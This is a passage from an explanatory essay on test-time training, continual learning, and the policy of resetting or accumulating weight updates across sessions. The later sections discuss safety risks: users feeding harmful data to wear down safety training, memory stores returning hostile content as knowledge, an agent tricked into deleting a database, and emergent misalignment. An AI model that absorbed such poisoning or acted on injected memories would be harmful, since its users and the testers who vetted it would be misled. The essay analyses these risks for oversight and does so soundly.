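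The evidence supports some of this. Dynamic evaluation stores style most readily, and a single user's writing probably has more continuity than 100 unrelated books. Facts are a bigger problem. Gwern acknowledges that models use information better when it is in their context than when it is in their weights, and wants the model to write paraphrases, questions and commentary on the user's texts and train on those too. The damage in Saka's experiment also casts doubt on Gwern's view that forgetting is largely solved, although Saka used a small model and did not mix older data into the training. Gwern planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing and chat logs.

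Even this system keeps a record outside the weights, in an append-only log of every text, command and answer. It can train a new model from the log at any time, so the user can move to a better base model without losing what the old one had learned.

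## Is reading a context the same as changing the weights?

In Saka's experiments, models could answer questions about a document in their context, but not about one they had only trained on, so reading and training look like different processes. But Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context affects a token exactly as a small change to the model's weights would. If prompting a model and updating its weights are interchangeable, it seems arbitrary to say that only the update produces a new, untested model.

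### The equivalence argument

Leaving aside some details, the argument for a single transformer block goes as follows:

1. The context can affect a token only through the attention layer, because the MLP after it processes each token by itself. Call the MLP's input *a* without the context and *a*_C with it.
2. The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, and everything it does afterwards depends only on the result.
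3. The result can change because the input changes or because the matrix changes. If some matrix *W*′ satisfies *W*′*a* = *W a*_C, then the block with *W*′ and no context gives the same output as the block with *W* and the context.
4. Such a matrix exists whenever *a* isn't zero.

To find it, write *W*′ = *W* + Δ*W*. The change then has to satisfy

Δ*W a* = *W*(*a*_C − *a*).

Many matrices do. The simplest is an outer product *u a*ᵀ, which turns *a* into *u*|*a*|², where |*a*|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. Choosing *u* to give the required result yields

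Δ*W* = *W*(*a*_C − *a*)*a*ᵀ / |*a*|².

Dherin and colleagues show that, of all the changes that work, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. It is also a delta-rule write, the kind DeltaNet makes to its fast weights, with *a* as the key, *W a*_C as the value and 1/|*a*|² as the write strength.

For example, let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves every input as it is, and let *a* = (1, 0) and *a*_C = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), so Δ*W* has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the patched matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as the context would have done, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

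In a real block, a skip connection also carries the attention output around the MLP, so the context reaches the block's output by a second path. Dherin and colleagues account for this with a second patch, which adds *a*_C − *a* to the block's final bias, a fixed vector added to its output. The argument then extends to a whole model one block at a time, since a correct output from one block is a correct input to the next. In their test on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched model without the context differed from the original with it by about one part in a million.

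### Why each token needs its own patch

The example also shows the main limit of the theorem. The patch has no effect on inputs perpendicular to *a*, so it doesn't help if the context should also change (0, 1). It changes the outputs for all other inputs, including any that the context wouldn't affect. For example, the patched matrix turns (2, 0) into (2, 2) even if the context should make no difference to that token. No other matrix would solve this problem, because any matrix's output for (2, 0) is twice its output for (1, 0).

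The theorem therefore doesn't supply one weight change that someone could save and reuse. Even with linear attention, where the context collects in a single fast-weight matrix, the patch to *W* depends on the token being processed. The theorem also doesn't remove the need to process the context, because the formula contains *a*_C, which can only be obtained by running the model with the context. Dherin and colleagues call the updates "implicit" because the hardware never carries them out.

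The theorem is general enough to cover both attention and recurrent layers, with either trained or random weights. An untrained network can't learn anything useful from a prompt, but its response to the prompt is still equivalent to a weight change, so the equivalence alone can't explain why trained models learn from examples in their context. Dherin and colleagues agree that the architecture matters. When they fed longer and longer contexts to two small models, the patches settled down in the model with attention but not in the recurrent one.

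### Extending the theorem to real models

In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result from the last token to every position in a text, with a different patch for each position, and to the arrangement of skip connections and normalization that most transformers use. They tested the formula on five-layer transformers that inferred a linear rule from 50 examples, each with a two-number input. The patched and original models agreed closely, but these models are tiny, and the test covered only one prediction step.

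*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) deals with language models that people actually use. Many of these have no bias to absorb the second patch, and their MLPs multiply the input by two matrices instead of one. For Google's Gemma models, Goldwaser and colleagues patch both matrices and a list of scaling factors at the end of the block. Similar patches work for Llama, Qwen and models that send each token to a few of many "expert" MLPs. The method would fail for a block that normalized its output without trainable scaling factors, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built that way.

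In one test, Gemma 3 1B had to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars. The patched model received the prompt only through its weights, which the researchers recomputed before every token to encode the prompt and the words generated so far. In 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same tokens as the original model. In the 16-bit format common in practice, the two agreed on only 87.5 percent of tokens, because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the formula brought agreement back to 100 percent. The method also worked on Falcon, a model from another developer, and on a larger Gemma model with an image in its context.

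This is convincing evidence that the mathematics holds in real networks. But the researchers had to run the original model with its full context to calculate each patch, and they warn that keeping the same patch while the model freely generates several tokens doesn't work. They describe their framework as a way to understand what a context does to each token, rather than an efficient way to run a model.

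### Approximating a context with one patch

A single patch can still be roughly right for many tokens. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B on examples of a task with and without the instruction, and recorded how the instruction changed the attention output at each layer. They then calculated the one matrix that fits all the token patches with the smallest squared error, and added the average shift as a fixed vector. The resulting "thought patch" stays in the weights and needs no prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

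| Task | Original model, with prompt | Patched model, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up one of 32 invented entries | 100 | 91 |

The patch conveys simple instructions well. In another test, the patched model rewrote toxic comments politely, and its output was about as clean as the prompted model's, though it kept less of the original meaning. The result for capitals is surprisingly poor, since the model presumably knew the capitals already and the patch only had to convey the task. The patch had to supply the invented entries, and accuracy fell sharply when the question used a different template from the one used to compute the patch. Saka's models had the same trouble with facts stored by gradient steps. A lasting patch is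 therefore possible, but it no longer reproduces the context exactly.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

An earlier argument for equivalence concerns prompts that contain worked examples followed by a new case. Language models often pick up a task from such examples, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) argues that a transformer can do this by training a small model inside its activations while its own weights stay fixed.

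Their construction relies on the fact that linear attention gives the same result as one gradient step from zero on all the examples at once, which Sun and colleagues later proved for TTT layers. Here the examples come from the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule *y* = 3*x*, and the task is to predict *y* for *x* = 4. One way to do this is to train a model with a single weight *w*, starting from 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, the gradient at *w* = 0 is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6)/2 = −7.5. A step with learning rate 0.4 gives *w* = 3, and the model predicts 3 × 4 = 12.

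A linear attention layer reaches the same number without training anything. With the *x* values as keys, the *y* values as values and 4 as the query, it returns

3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4) = 60.

Scaling this by the learning rate divided by the number of examples, 0.4/2 = 0.2, gives 12 again.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on many random regression problems with ten examples each. The learned weights almost exactly matched the hand-built ones. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, partly by learning to correct for the shape of the loss. The researchers expect this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full-sized transformers.

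Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this shows what transformers can do, not what language models actually do. The small models had trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text and acquires in-context learning along the way. The hand-built weights are also unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse.

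Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. A gradient step on the average error of several examples is the same whatever their order, but the model's predictions changed when the same eight examples were reordered in the prompt. Reordering affected these predictions more than it affected those of models fine-tuned with common methods that do depend on order. The model's most probable words also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning needed far more data than prompting. When sorting news stories by topic, it reached 42 percent accuracy with eight examples and 69 percent with 512. Shen and colleagues couldn't check every part of the network for a hidden model that learns by gradient descent, so they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

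The best-known evidence from real language models comes from Dai and colleagues, who reported that examples in a prompt shift a model's activations in much the same direction as fine-tuning on them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the measurement on untrained networks, which can't learn in context. The untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five datasets when the measurement compared the outputs of the attention layers. The trained network scored higher on three of the five when it compared attention patterns, so some similarity may be real.

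They also point out that information flows differently in the two processes. When a model reads a prompt, each layer depends only on the layers before it. In gradient descent, the update to a layer also depends on the layers after it, because the error comes from the end of the network. In-context learning more closely resembled a modified form of gradient descent that updates each layer using only the information available at that layer, but the similarity was still low. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for the attention output and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention pattern.

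These objections count against the idea that reading examples amounts to fine-tuning the model on them. They don't affect the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, because its patches come from *a*_C, which already reflects the order of the examples, and proceed through the layers from first to last. But the theorem avoids the objections by being a weaker claim. Dherin and colleagues show that the patches for longer and longer contexts form a series of gradient steps, on a loss that changes with each token. They acknowledge that this is largely a matter of algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be described this way. Their evidence for something more is that, in a transformer trained on regression, the implicit patches and actual fine-tuning reduced the error similarly and pointed in similar directions. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found a match for regression, so this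 result is little evidence about ordinary text.

### The same material in context and in weights

Researchers can compare the two by giving a model the same material in context or through finetuning, then testing what it can do. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) makes this comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using made-up facts that the model couldn't have seen in training.

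One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model reads a name followed by its description, and then has to choose which of four names matches the description. With the dataset in its context, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose descriptions came first, and the fine-tuned model preferred their names because it had learned to produce them after a description.

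The gap was smaller in other tests. Reading the facts in context had a noticeable but weaker advantage over fine-tuning with nonsense comparisons (if femp are more dangerous than glon, are glon less dangerous than femp?), and a large one in simple syllogisms. Another dataset contained a network of facts about 110 invented categories. The fine-tuned model did better than chance there even on reversed facts, perhaps because related facts pointed to the same answer. Reading in context was still better overall, even though the context included only an eighth of the documents from the largest datasets, which were somewhat repetitive. But neither method worked well when the model had only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to.

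Lampinen and colleagues largely closed the gap by changing the training data. They had a model read the material in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model often did better than a model given the original material in context. Saka's most successful adapter was similarly trained on judgments the model had made with a rule in its prompt. Weights can evidently hold this kind of knowledge in a usable form, but it helps if the model first works out the consequences in context. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and their nonsense words may have made the in-context tests harder.

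Fine-tuning did better in a more recent comparison. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages made of meaningless strings of symbols that follow fixed rules. After seeing some correct strings, a model had to give a higher probability to new correct strings than to strings with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every model eventually scored above 0.99 with fine-tuning. With up to 32 examples in the context, each model family's average ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same number of examples.

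That advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the rules after the model had learned the language. Both methods then performed about equally, and did well only on the language closest to the original. The researchers also compared the probabilities the model assigned to strings under each method. These probabilities were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The better the model learned the language, the more the result depended on how it had learned it, whereas one would expect the results to converge if the two methods were equivalent.

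Ghosh and colleagues attribute the conflicting results of earlier studies to unfair comparisons, in which one method had more examples or a larger model, or fine-tuning stopped after a single pass. Their own disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues probably stems more from the difference in tasks. Recognizing another string from the same language is close to what the model practiced, but reversing a fact means using it in a form the model never practiced. Fine-tuning seems good at the first kind of task, which fits the finding that dynamic evaluation picks up style more readily than facts. However, both studies used ordinary fine-tuning, and a model whose outer loop has prepared it for updates, such as one with TTT layers, might generalize differently.

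### From equivalence to interchangeability

The theorem undermines the idea that reading a context and changing weights are fundamentally different kinds of computation, because both descriptions give the same output for any one token. A prompt can therefore change a model's behavior as drastically as a weight update can, at least while the prompt is in the context.

The equivalence lasts only as long as the context, though. Each implicit patch is computed anew from the context, so no more can be computed once a server deletes the conversation. A real change to *W* stays until someone reverses it, and it affects every input that passes through the matrix, including other users' inputs if they share the weights. It may also teach the model something different from what the model would learn from the same text in context, as the example of the fictional celebrities shows.

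This difference matters for testing. Each patched model in the theorem behaves like the original model with some context, so testers can explore the same behavior by varying the original model's prompt. A saved thought patch only approximates a context, and later users add their own prompts on top of it, so tests of the original weights alone don't cover that combination.

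## Reset, persistence or accumulation after a session

A weight update outlasts the text that caused it only if the software running the model keeps it. When a session ends, the software can discard the changes (reset), save them and load that same copy for every later session (persistence), or start the next session with the weights as the last one left them (accumulation).

Let θ₀ be the weights that testers evaluated, θ* one saved set of updated weights, and θₛ the weights at the end of session *s*. For example, the weight in the introduction's one-weight model starts at 0.5, and a gradient step in session 1 moves it to 1.3, which the operator may save. In session 2 the model receives the input 1, for which the right answer is 0.5.

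| Policy | Session *s* begins with | Session 3 of the example begins with |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | θ₀ | 0.5 |
| Persistence | θ* | 1.3 |
| Accumulation | θₛ₋₁ | 1.14 |

With a reset, the model starts session 2 with a weight of 0.5 and already gives the right answer, so the weight doesn't change. Under the other two policies, the weight starts session 2 at 1.3, and a gradient step lowers it to 1.14. Persistence discards that change after the session, while accumulation keeps it. A model can therefore keep learning during sessions under any of the three policies.

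Accumulation also makes the order of sessions matter. If the two sessions had been reversed, the model would have begun session 3 at 1.3 instead of 1.14. Testers who knew every text an accumulating model had read would still need to know the order in which it read them.

### Whose sessions a change affects

The scope of a weight change is the set of people whose later use of the model it affects. Resetting the weights after every session limits a change to that session. A change that persists can affect one user, one team, or everyone who uses the model.

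| Policy | One user or team | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | an adapter trained once on a customer's documents | an ordinary new release, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Accumulation | Gwern's guardian angel, which trains on its user's answers | a single memory that every user's sessions write to |

Policy and scope determine how many models there are to test. Suppose 1,000 people hold 100 sessions each. With resets, all 100,000 sessions begin with the same model. If each person has one saved update, there are 1,000 starting models. If each person's updates accumulate, there can be nearly 100,000 starting models, most of them used for only one session.

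Sharing one accumulating model among all 1,000 people wouldn't reduce that number much, and it would let one person's text change the answers other people get. A busy server therefore has to keep users' states separate for safety as well as privacy.

### What published designs do

Most of the designs described so far reset, including TTT layers, ParaTTT, In-Place TTT and ETT. In layers with an outer loop, the reset is part of the design, because training prepares the network only for updates that start from *W*₀. A layer that started with weights left over from many other people's conversations would be in a state the network wasn't trained for. It might still work, since a long text also moves the weights some way from *W*₀, but good results on separate documents don't show that it would. Di Nepi and colleagues found no benefit from continuing to train a Titans memory by itself.

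Dynamic evaluation usually has no outer loop, so its updates can start from any weights, and resetting them is often just a choice about how to run the benchmark. Saka restored the original weights before each document, which kept one document from affecting the next one's score, but the method doesn't require this. *Mind the Gap* and TTRL let updates accumulate.

Two studies compared resetting the weights with carrying updates over, and neither policy was better in every case. Rannen-Triki and colleagues got better results from resetting on a set of 100 old books. Akyürek and colleagues found that sharing one adapter across tasks helped on BIG-Bench Hard but not on ARC, where the tasks' rules conflict. Carrying updates over seems to help when the sessions have something in common.

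Few designs aim for weight changes that outlast a session. One is Google's sleep framework, which moves recent content into slower parameters. Most other evidence about accumulation comes from experiments that leave out the reset.

### Fast-weight Product Key Memory

One such experiment is in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, by Zhao and Jones (2026) of the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their layer stores content in a table of 262,144 slots, and each token reads only eight of them. To find those eight without comparing the query with every slot, the layer splits the query in half and compares each half with 512 short keys. Each slot corresponds to a pair of these keys, one for each half, so the layer can search all 512 × 512 = 262,144 slots with only 1,024 comparisons.

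The layer normally writes after every 512 tokens. It takes a gradient step on the squared error between the slots' output and the target output, changing the contents of only the slots that tokens in that chunk read. A write to an ordinary fast-weight matrix can disturb everything stored in it, but here text on a new subject could in principle leave the slots used for an old one unchanged. Zhao and Jones cite earlier work in which fine-tuning the same kind of slow memory slot by slot reduced catastrophic forgetting.

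In their perplexity tests, they deliberately carried the fast weights over from each 4,000-token segment to the next, through test sets of 8 million tokens. The memory clearly improved predictions on long documents in models without full attention. Models with unrestricted full attention gained little, because they learned to ignore the memory. Part of the improvement probably comes from what earlier segments left in the memory, which a reset every 4,000 tokens would have removed. Comparisons with a model that starts afresh on each sequence have to allow for this difference.

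The harder test used six kinds of text: mathematics exercises, court opinions, philosophy papers, medical articles, technical chat logs and patents. The model read 4 million tokens of each in turn, updating its fast weights throughout while its slow weights stayed fixed. After each stage, Zhao and Jones measured how well it predicted separate 4-million-token samples of all six. Predictions improved quickly in the domain the model had just read, but reading later domains often erased the gain. They conclude that new content displaces the old, and that lasting learning would need some additional way to retain it.

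This is probably because the new domain has rewritten most of the table by the end of a stage. Four million tokens that read eight slots each make 32 million reads per layer, or about 120 per slot if the reads are spread evenly. A second training objective encourages an even spread by changing the keys so that reads don't concentrate on a few slots.

Repetition improves recall. In a separate test, the model had to find a six-digit number hidden in a long text. After one reading, versions without full attention often succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. A second reading raised this to more than 50 percent in many cases, and further readings raised it to more than 70 percent. An accumulating memory of this type would thus retain what a user often repeats better than an instruction given once, months ago.

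These were small models, built on networks of about 112 million parameters, and a larger table would take longer to fill. But the experiment shows that fast weights can accumulate updates and still lose much of their useful content. Losing that content doesn't return a model to its tested state, because after the sixth domain the fast weights still contained whatever remained from reading 24 million tokens.

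### Image classifiers that never stop adapting

Researchers have run much longer experiments on image classifiers. A classifier trained on clear photographs makes many mistakes in fog or snow, or when dust collects on the lens. Test-time adaptation updates some of its weights on the images it receives, without correct labels. A common method, Tent, trains the classifier to make more confident predictions by lowering their entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible classes. This often helps at first, but a classifier can also reach very low entropy by confidently giving the same answer to every image.

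*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark long enough to show models collapsing as they adapt, meaning that their accuracy falls below that of the original model without adaptation. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual benchmark. Every image has two kinds of corruption, and one slowly gets stronger as the other fades, while the overall difficulty stays roughly constant.

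Their own method, RDumb, is the same as an existing method called ETA, except that it restores the original weights every 1,000 updates. Each update uses 64 images, so RDumb resets about 117 times in a run. The table gives the percentage of images that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly.

| Method | What carries over | Shorter benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
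| No adaptation | nothing | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Normalization only | nothing | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| ETA | all updates | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | all updates, with a pull toward the original weights | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | at most 1,000 updates | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The comparison between ETA and RDumb is the most informative, because both train on the same loss. On the medium runs, ETA ended at 1.1 percent accuracy and RDumb at 38.9 percent. The normalization method adjusts the network to the average and spread of its internal signals in each batch of images, then starts again with the next batch. It never collapsed, but it scored only 27.9 percent. Accumulating some changes across batches clearly helped, as long as the accumulation was limited.

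EATA's scores came closest to RDumb's. It adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights, much like the one Krause and colleagues used in dynamic evaluation. Averaged over all the benchmarks, EATA scored 35.5 percent and RDumb 37.9 percent, though EATA scored slightly higher on two of the nine network designs. With a vision transformer on the medium runs, EATA scored 38.5 percent despite the penalty, while the same network scored 42.0 percent without adaptation and 50.2 percent with RDumb.

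ETA's failure did not show up on the older, shorter benchmark, where it was the second-best method. CoTTA, which restores a random 0.1 percent of the weights at every step, also finished that benchmark well above the original model but collapsed on the longer one. A developer who tested an accumulating model for only a week could likewise miss a later collapse.

RDumb's periodic reset stops errors from building up over time, but it doesn't limit whom they affect between resets. If one adapting classifier served many customers, each customer's images would influence its predictions for the others until the next reset.

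### Resetting when and where it seems necessary

A fixed schedule may restore the original weights unnecessarily or too late, and it discards any useful adaptation the model has made. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each of RDumb's resets and takes a while to recover. The paper's alternative resets only part of the network, and only when it detects a risk of collapse.

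The warning sign is a classifier that has begun to favor a few classes. The program averages the network's raw scores over a batch, converts them to probabilities *p*, and computes

*C* = Σ *p* log *p*,

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. With four classes, equal probabilities give *C* = −1.39. If one class gets 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, *C* rises to −0.17. The program compares *C* with its running average since the last reset, and resets when the current value is higher. On the hard runs of the long benchmark, *C* tracked the accuracy of ETA closely, with a correlation of 0.88 in strength.

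How far *C* exceeds its average determines how much of the network to reset. The program starts with the layers nearest the output because training on wrong labels tends to damage them first. In a 15-layer network, resetting half would restore the last eight layers and leave the first seven unchanged. The method also keeps running averages of earlier adapted weights, and during later training it pulls the weights that mattered most back toward those averages. A reset layer can therefore recover some of what it had learned.

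Lim and colleagues report a 44 percent improvement over the best previous method on the hard runs. This is presumably a relative gain, since RDumb got only 9.6 percent of images right there with ResNet-50.

The improvement has a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. Each of RDumb's resets restores exactly the weights that testers evaluated. With selective resets, the early layers may go a long time without returning to their original values, and the stored averages bring back traces of old adaptation even in the layers that were reset. The detector that triggers a reset also detects only one kind of failure. A classifier that had become worse at recognizing pedestrians, but still spread its answers over many classes, might never trigger a reset.

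### What may not carry over to language models

These classifiers collapse because they train on their own guesses, so confidence in a wrong answer can grow with every step. A language model that takes gradient steps on a user's document has a better signal, because the text contains the actual next token. In the experiment with 100 books, even the continuously updated model had a lower final loss than the fixed one.

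The danger is more immediate when a language model trains on its own output, as in TTRL and TTT-E2E. Agents produce far more text than their users do, so an agent that accumulates weight changes across sessions might learn mostly from its own text. No experiment described here has run such an agent for nearly as many updates as the 117,000 in one run of the image benchmark.

The two tasks also differ in what is worth keeping. A classifier that has adapted to fog has little use for that adaptation once the fog lifts, and the benchmark doesn't reward keeping it. A user who has spent a month teaching an assistant about a project would lose a lot in a reset. RDumb's advantage is therefore weak evidence about whether resetting is the best policy for personal memory. The interval of 1,000 updates doesn't transfer either, since Press and colleagues chose it by testing values on other types of image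 corruption.

The image experiments mainly adjust the scale and offset of signals inside the network, and they measure whether the labels are right. In a language model, successive updates can also weaken its training to refuse some requests, even while ordinary accuracy looks fine. A detector based on accuracy or repetitive output would miss this change.

### Companies that want updates to last

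Commercial models mostly change at long intervals and for everyone at once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the standard procedure, in which developers retrain a model on both old and new information. Some startups want to keep separate, lasting updates for each customer instead.

The best funded of these appears to be Engram, which came out of stealth in June 2026 with $98 million and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal software company Harvey, according to Quartz (2026). Engram says that today's models read a company's documents over and over and forget everything when the chat closes. It proposes to take a strong pretrained model and train it further on the customer's material.

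Two of Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain the method in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*. The company trains a model for each team, usually by fitting adapters such as LoRA to a shared base. This requires access to the weights, so it is easiest with open models. Engram first turns a team's documents, conversations and feedback into training exercises, which is sensible because Saka's models learned facts poorly from plain text. Biderman says that a trained model can answer some questions about people and priorities in 100 tokens, while a leading model without the training would use 100,000.

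Engram's website describes its models as "always training", but neither founder says how often a team's weights change, or whether each round of training continues from the last adapter, which would be accumulation, or makes a new one from the base model and all the stored documents. A customer might not notice the difference, since the model would improve over time either way, but it matters considerably to a tester. A rebuilt adapter depends on a known set of documents, and deleting a document before the next rebuild removes its influence, while an accumulating adapter depends on every document it was trained on and the order of training.

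Biderman says that many facts about a company are hard to store in weights because they change constantly, and that the training must not damage the rest of the model. One person may also need several separate memories. Lin doesn't want ChatGPT's memory to carry over between her personal life and her work, and gives the example of a model recommending bed sheets because she recently trained another model on a graphics processor.

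Engram's announced plans go well beyond what is in use. When Engram launched, Notion cofounder Simon Last said that Notion was testing Engram's models inside its new custom agents, according to Venture Capital Access Online. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* reports that the work with Microsoft 365 is still a pilot. The models for Harvey, which would find precedents across a law firm's cases, are in development. Engram has also advertised for an engineer to design secure storage for customers' raw data and "per-user model weights". The founders envision a personal model for everyone in the next five to ten years.

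Cartridges, a method that some of Engram's founders developed before the company existed, is a clear case of persistence. It prepares a collection of documents once. A model generates synthetic conversations about the documents, and training on these produces a compact attention cache that the model can load for any later question. AI Engineer explains that this spreads the computation needed for preparation over many queries. The cache stays the same between queries, so an operator could test it once, like a release. Unlike an ordinary key-value cache, it is trained by gradient descent, but the model's own weights never change.

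Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that the seven-month-old First Person Labs wants to make models more personal than ChatGPT, which remembers details about its users, or Claude Code, which takes notes on their preferences. Both products personalize a model through text in its context. A competitor could try to do better with weight updates or with better notes, so customers can't tell from the goal alone which kind of memory the company would keep.

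## Does persistence depend on storage or on duration?

A company that wants its assistant to remember a customer can store what the assistant learns in a text file or in the model's weights. On what could be called the storage view, this choice determines how dangerous the memory is, because changes to the weights are lasting and risky, while changes to the context end with the conversation. On the duration view, the danger depends on how long a change affects behavior and whose use it affects, regardless of where it is stored.

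The storage view fits chatbots without memory, where a prompt's effects end with the chat while a faulty weight update affects every conversation until the developer withdraws it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises concerns about continual learning, a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge after release, largely for this reason. Continual learning typically requires changing the model's parameters, so a safe model could become unsafe because malicious users fed it harmful data or because it accidentally unlearned its safety training.

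Defenders of the duration view can point to products that change between sessions although their weights don't. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that memory defaults and system instructions can alter what a fixed model does across sessions. OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt was one such change.

### The persistence horizon

The persistence horizon of a change is how long it goes on affecting behavior, counted in tokens, sessions or time. To measure it, one could take two copies of a system that differ in a single experience and give them the same requests in new sessions. For example, only one copy might have had a conversation in which the user praised a risky investment. Let *D*(*n*) be the average difference between their answers *n* sessions later, and ε the smallest difference worth caring about. The horizon is the largest *n* for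 which *D*(*n*) is greater than ε. For a chatbot without memory, it is zero. If a memory feature records the praise and loads it into every chat, the horizon extends until someone deletes the entry.

How long a stored change affects a system's behavior depends on the requests that follow. A note about investments may make no difference for months, until the user asks about a pension, so a short experiment can only establish a minimum duration. The comparison also has to cover the whole system, because a weight change can have effects that remain after the weights are reset. Suppose an agent's TTT layer adapts to a document, and the agent writes a summary that reflects the adaptation. If the software resets the weights a minute later but saves the summary, some of the weight change's influence may last for years.

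Text memory can also be short-lived. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark for how agents acquire skills over long periods, includes an agent with two text stores. One disappears when the session ends, and the agent's software automatically refines the notes in it after every 25 of the agent's turns. The other is a global store that later sessions load, and a note goes there only if the agent sets an option called "global".

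### Testing the argument for duration

The case for the duration view can be set out in four steps:

1. Safety testing fails when a model's later behavior departs from the behavior that testers saw.
2. A text memory can cause lasting departures without any change to the weights.
3. Software can discard a weight change within seconds.
4. Whether a change is in weights or in text is therefore a poor guide to whether it undermines testing.

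Step 1 is too broad. A model doesn't need retesting just because it has started answering in rhyme. Testers try many contexts and see a range of behavior, so a departure matters only if it leaves that range in a harmful direction. Step 1 also doesn't mention duration, which is a bigger problem. A prompt that gets a model past its safety training for ten minutes causes a departure too, so the argument must also assume that lasting departures undermine testing in a way brief ones don't.

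A good reason to accept this assumption is that once changes carry over between sessions, tests of the original model strictly describe only each user's first session. But how long test results stay valid is a separate question from how much harm a model does. For example, someone could trick an agent into deleting a company's database in a single session.

Step 2 is better supported. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a system that writes to memory may later retrieve misleading or hostile content as if it were legitimate knowledge, without setting off filters that look for discrete problems. A defender of the storage view could reply that the model hasn't changed, since it still gives the same response to the same input, and that testers could have included the memory in the input.

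Testers could in principle fake a memory that has grown over months, but it would be hard. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (the third post in a 2026 sequence on LessWrong, a forum with many writers on AI safety) argues that testers may be able to build artificial memories as large as real ones, but probably can't reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real memory, such as when something the agent learned in March influenced what it did and wrote down in June.

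Step 3 is true of the many test-time training methods that reset after each document. But it describes what software can do, and an operator may choose not to reset the weights or may not have kept a copy of the originals.

Where a change is stored is a poor guide to how long it lasts but may still be a good guide to other things that matter for safety.

### What storage does predict

Anyone can read a memory file, but not an adapter. According to the LessWrong post, nearly all the risks of continual learning are much more severe when nobody can read the updates. With a text memory, a filter can check what the agent retained as well as what it was shown. This helps against an attacker who feeds an agent harmful material one item at a time, which is harder to spot than a complete fine-tuning dataset.

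However, readability is a matter of degree. According to the post, researchers may learn to interpret some weight updates, and stored activations can correspond closely to a particular text, as in Cartridges. A plain sentence can also have effects that a reader wouldn't predict. "Prefers short answers" looks harmless in a file, but it might lead a model to leave out a warning about a drug interaction, and only testing would reveal that.

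A second objection is that weight changes can affect unrelated behavior, as when storing facts made Saka's small model worse at mathematics. The LessWrong post also mentions emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many others, and says that it has many unexpected triggers. A note in the context can also have unrelated effects. If it describes the user as a security professional, it may affect answers about chemistry as well as about networks. But removing the note restores the tested behavior because the weights haven't changed, whereas undoing a series of weight updates requires a saved copy. The objection is therefore hard to answer for adapters that accumulate, but much weaker for updates that a reset removes.

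Text memories and weight changes both vary in how widely they apply. A text memory acts only when software loads it, so a store with thousands of entries stays mostly unread, but an instruction file that opens every session is always active. A change to the base weights can affect every token, but an adapter that the operator loads for one customer has no effect on the others.

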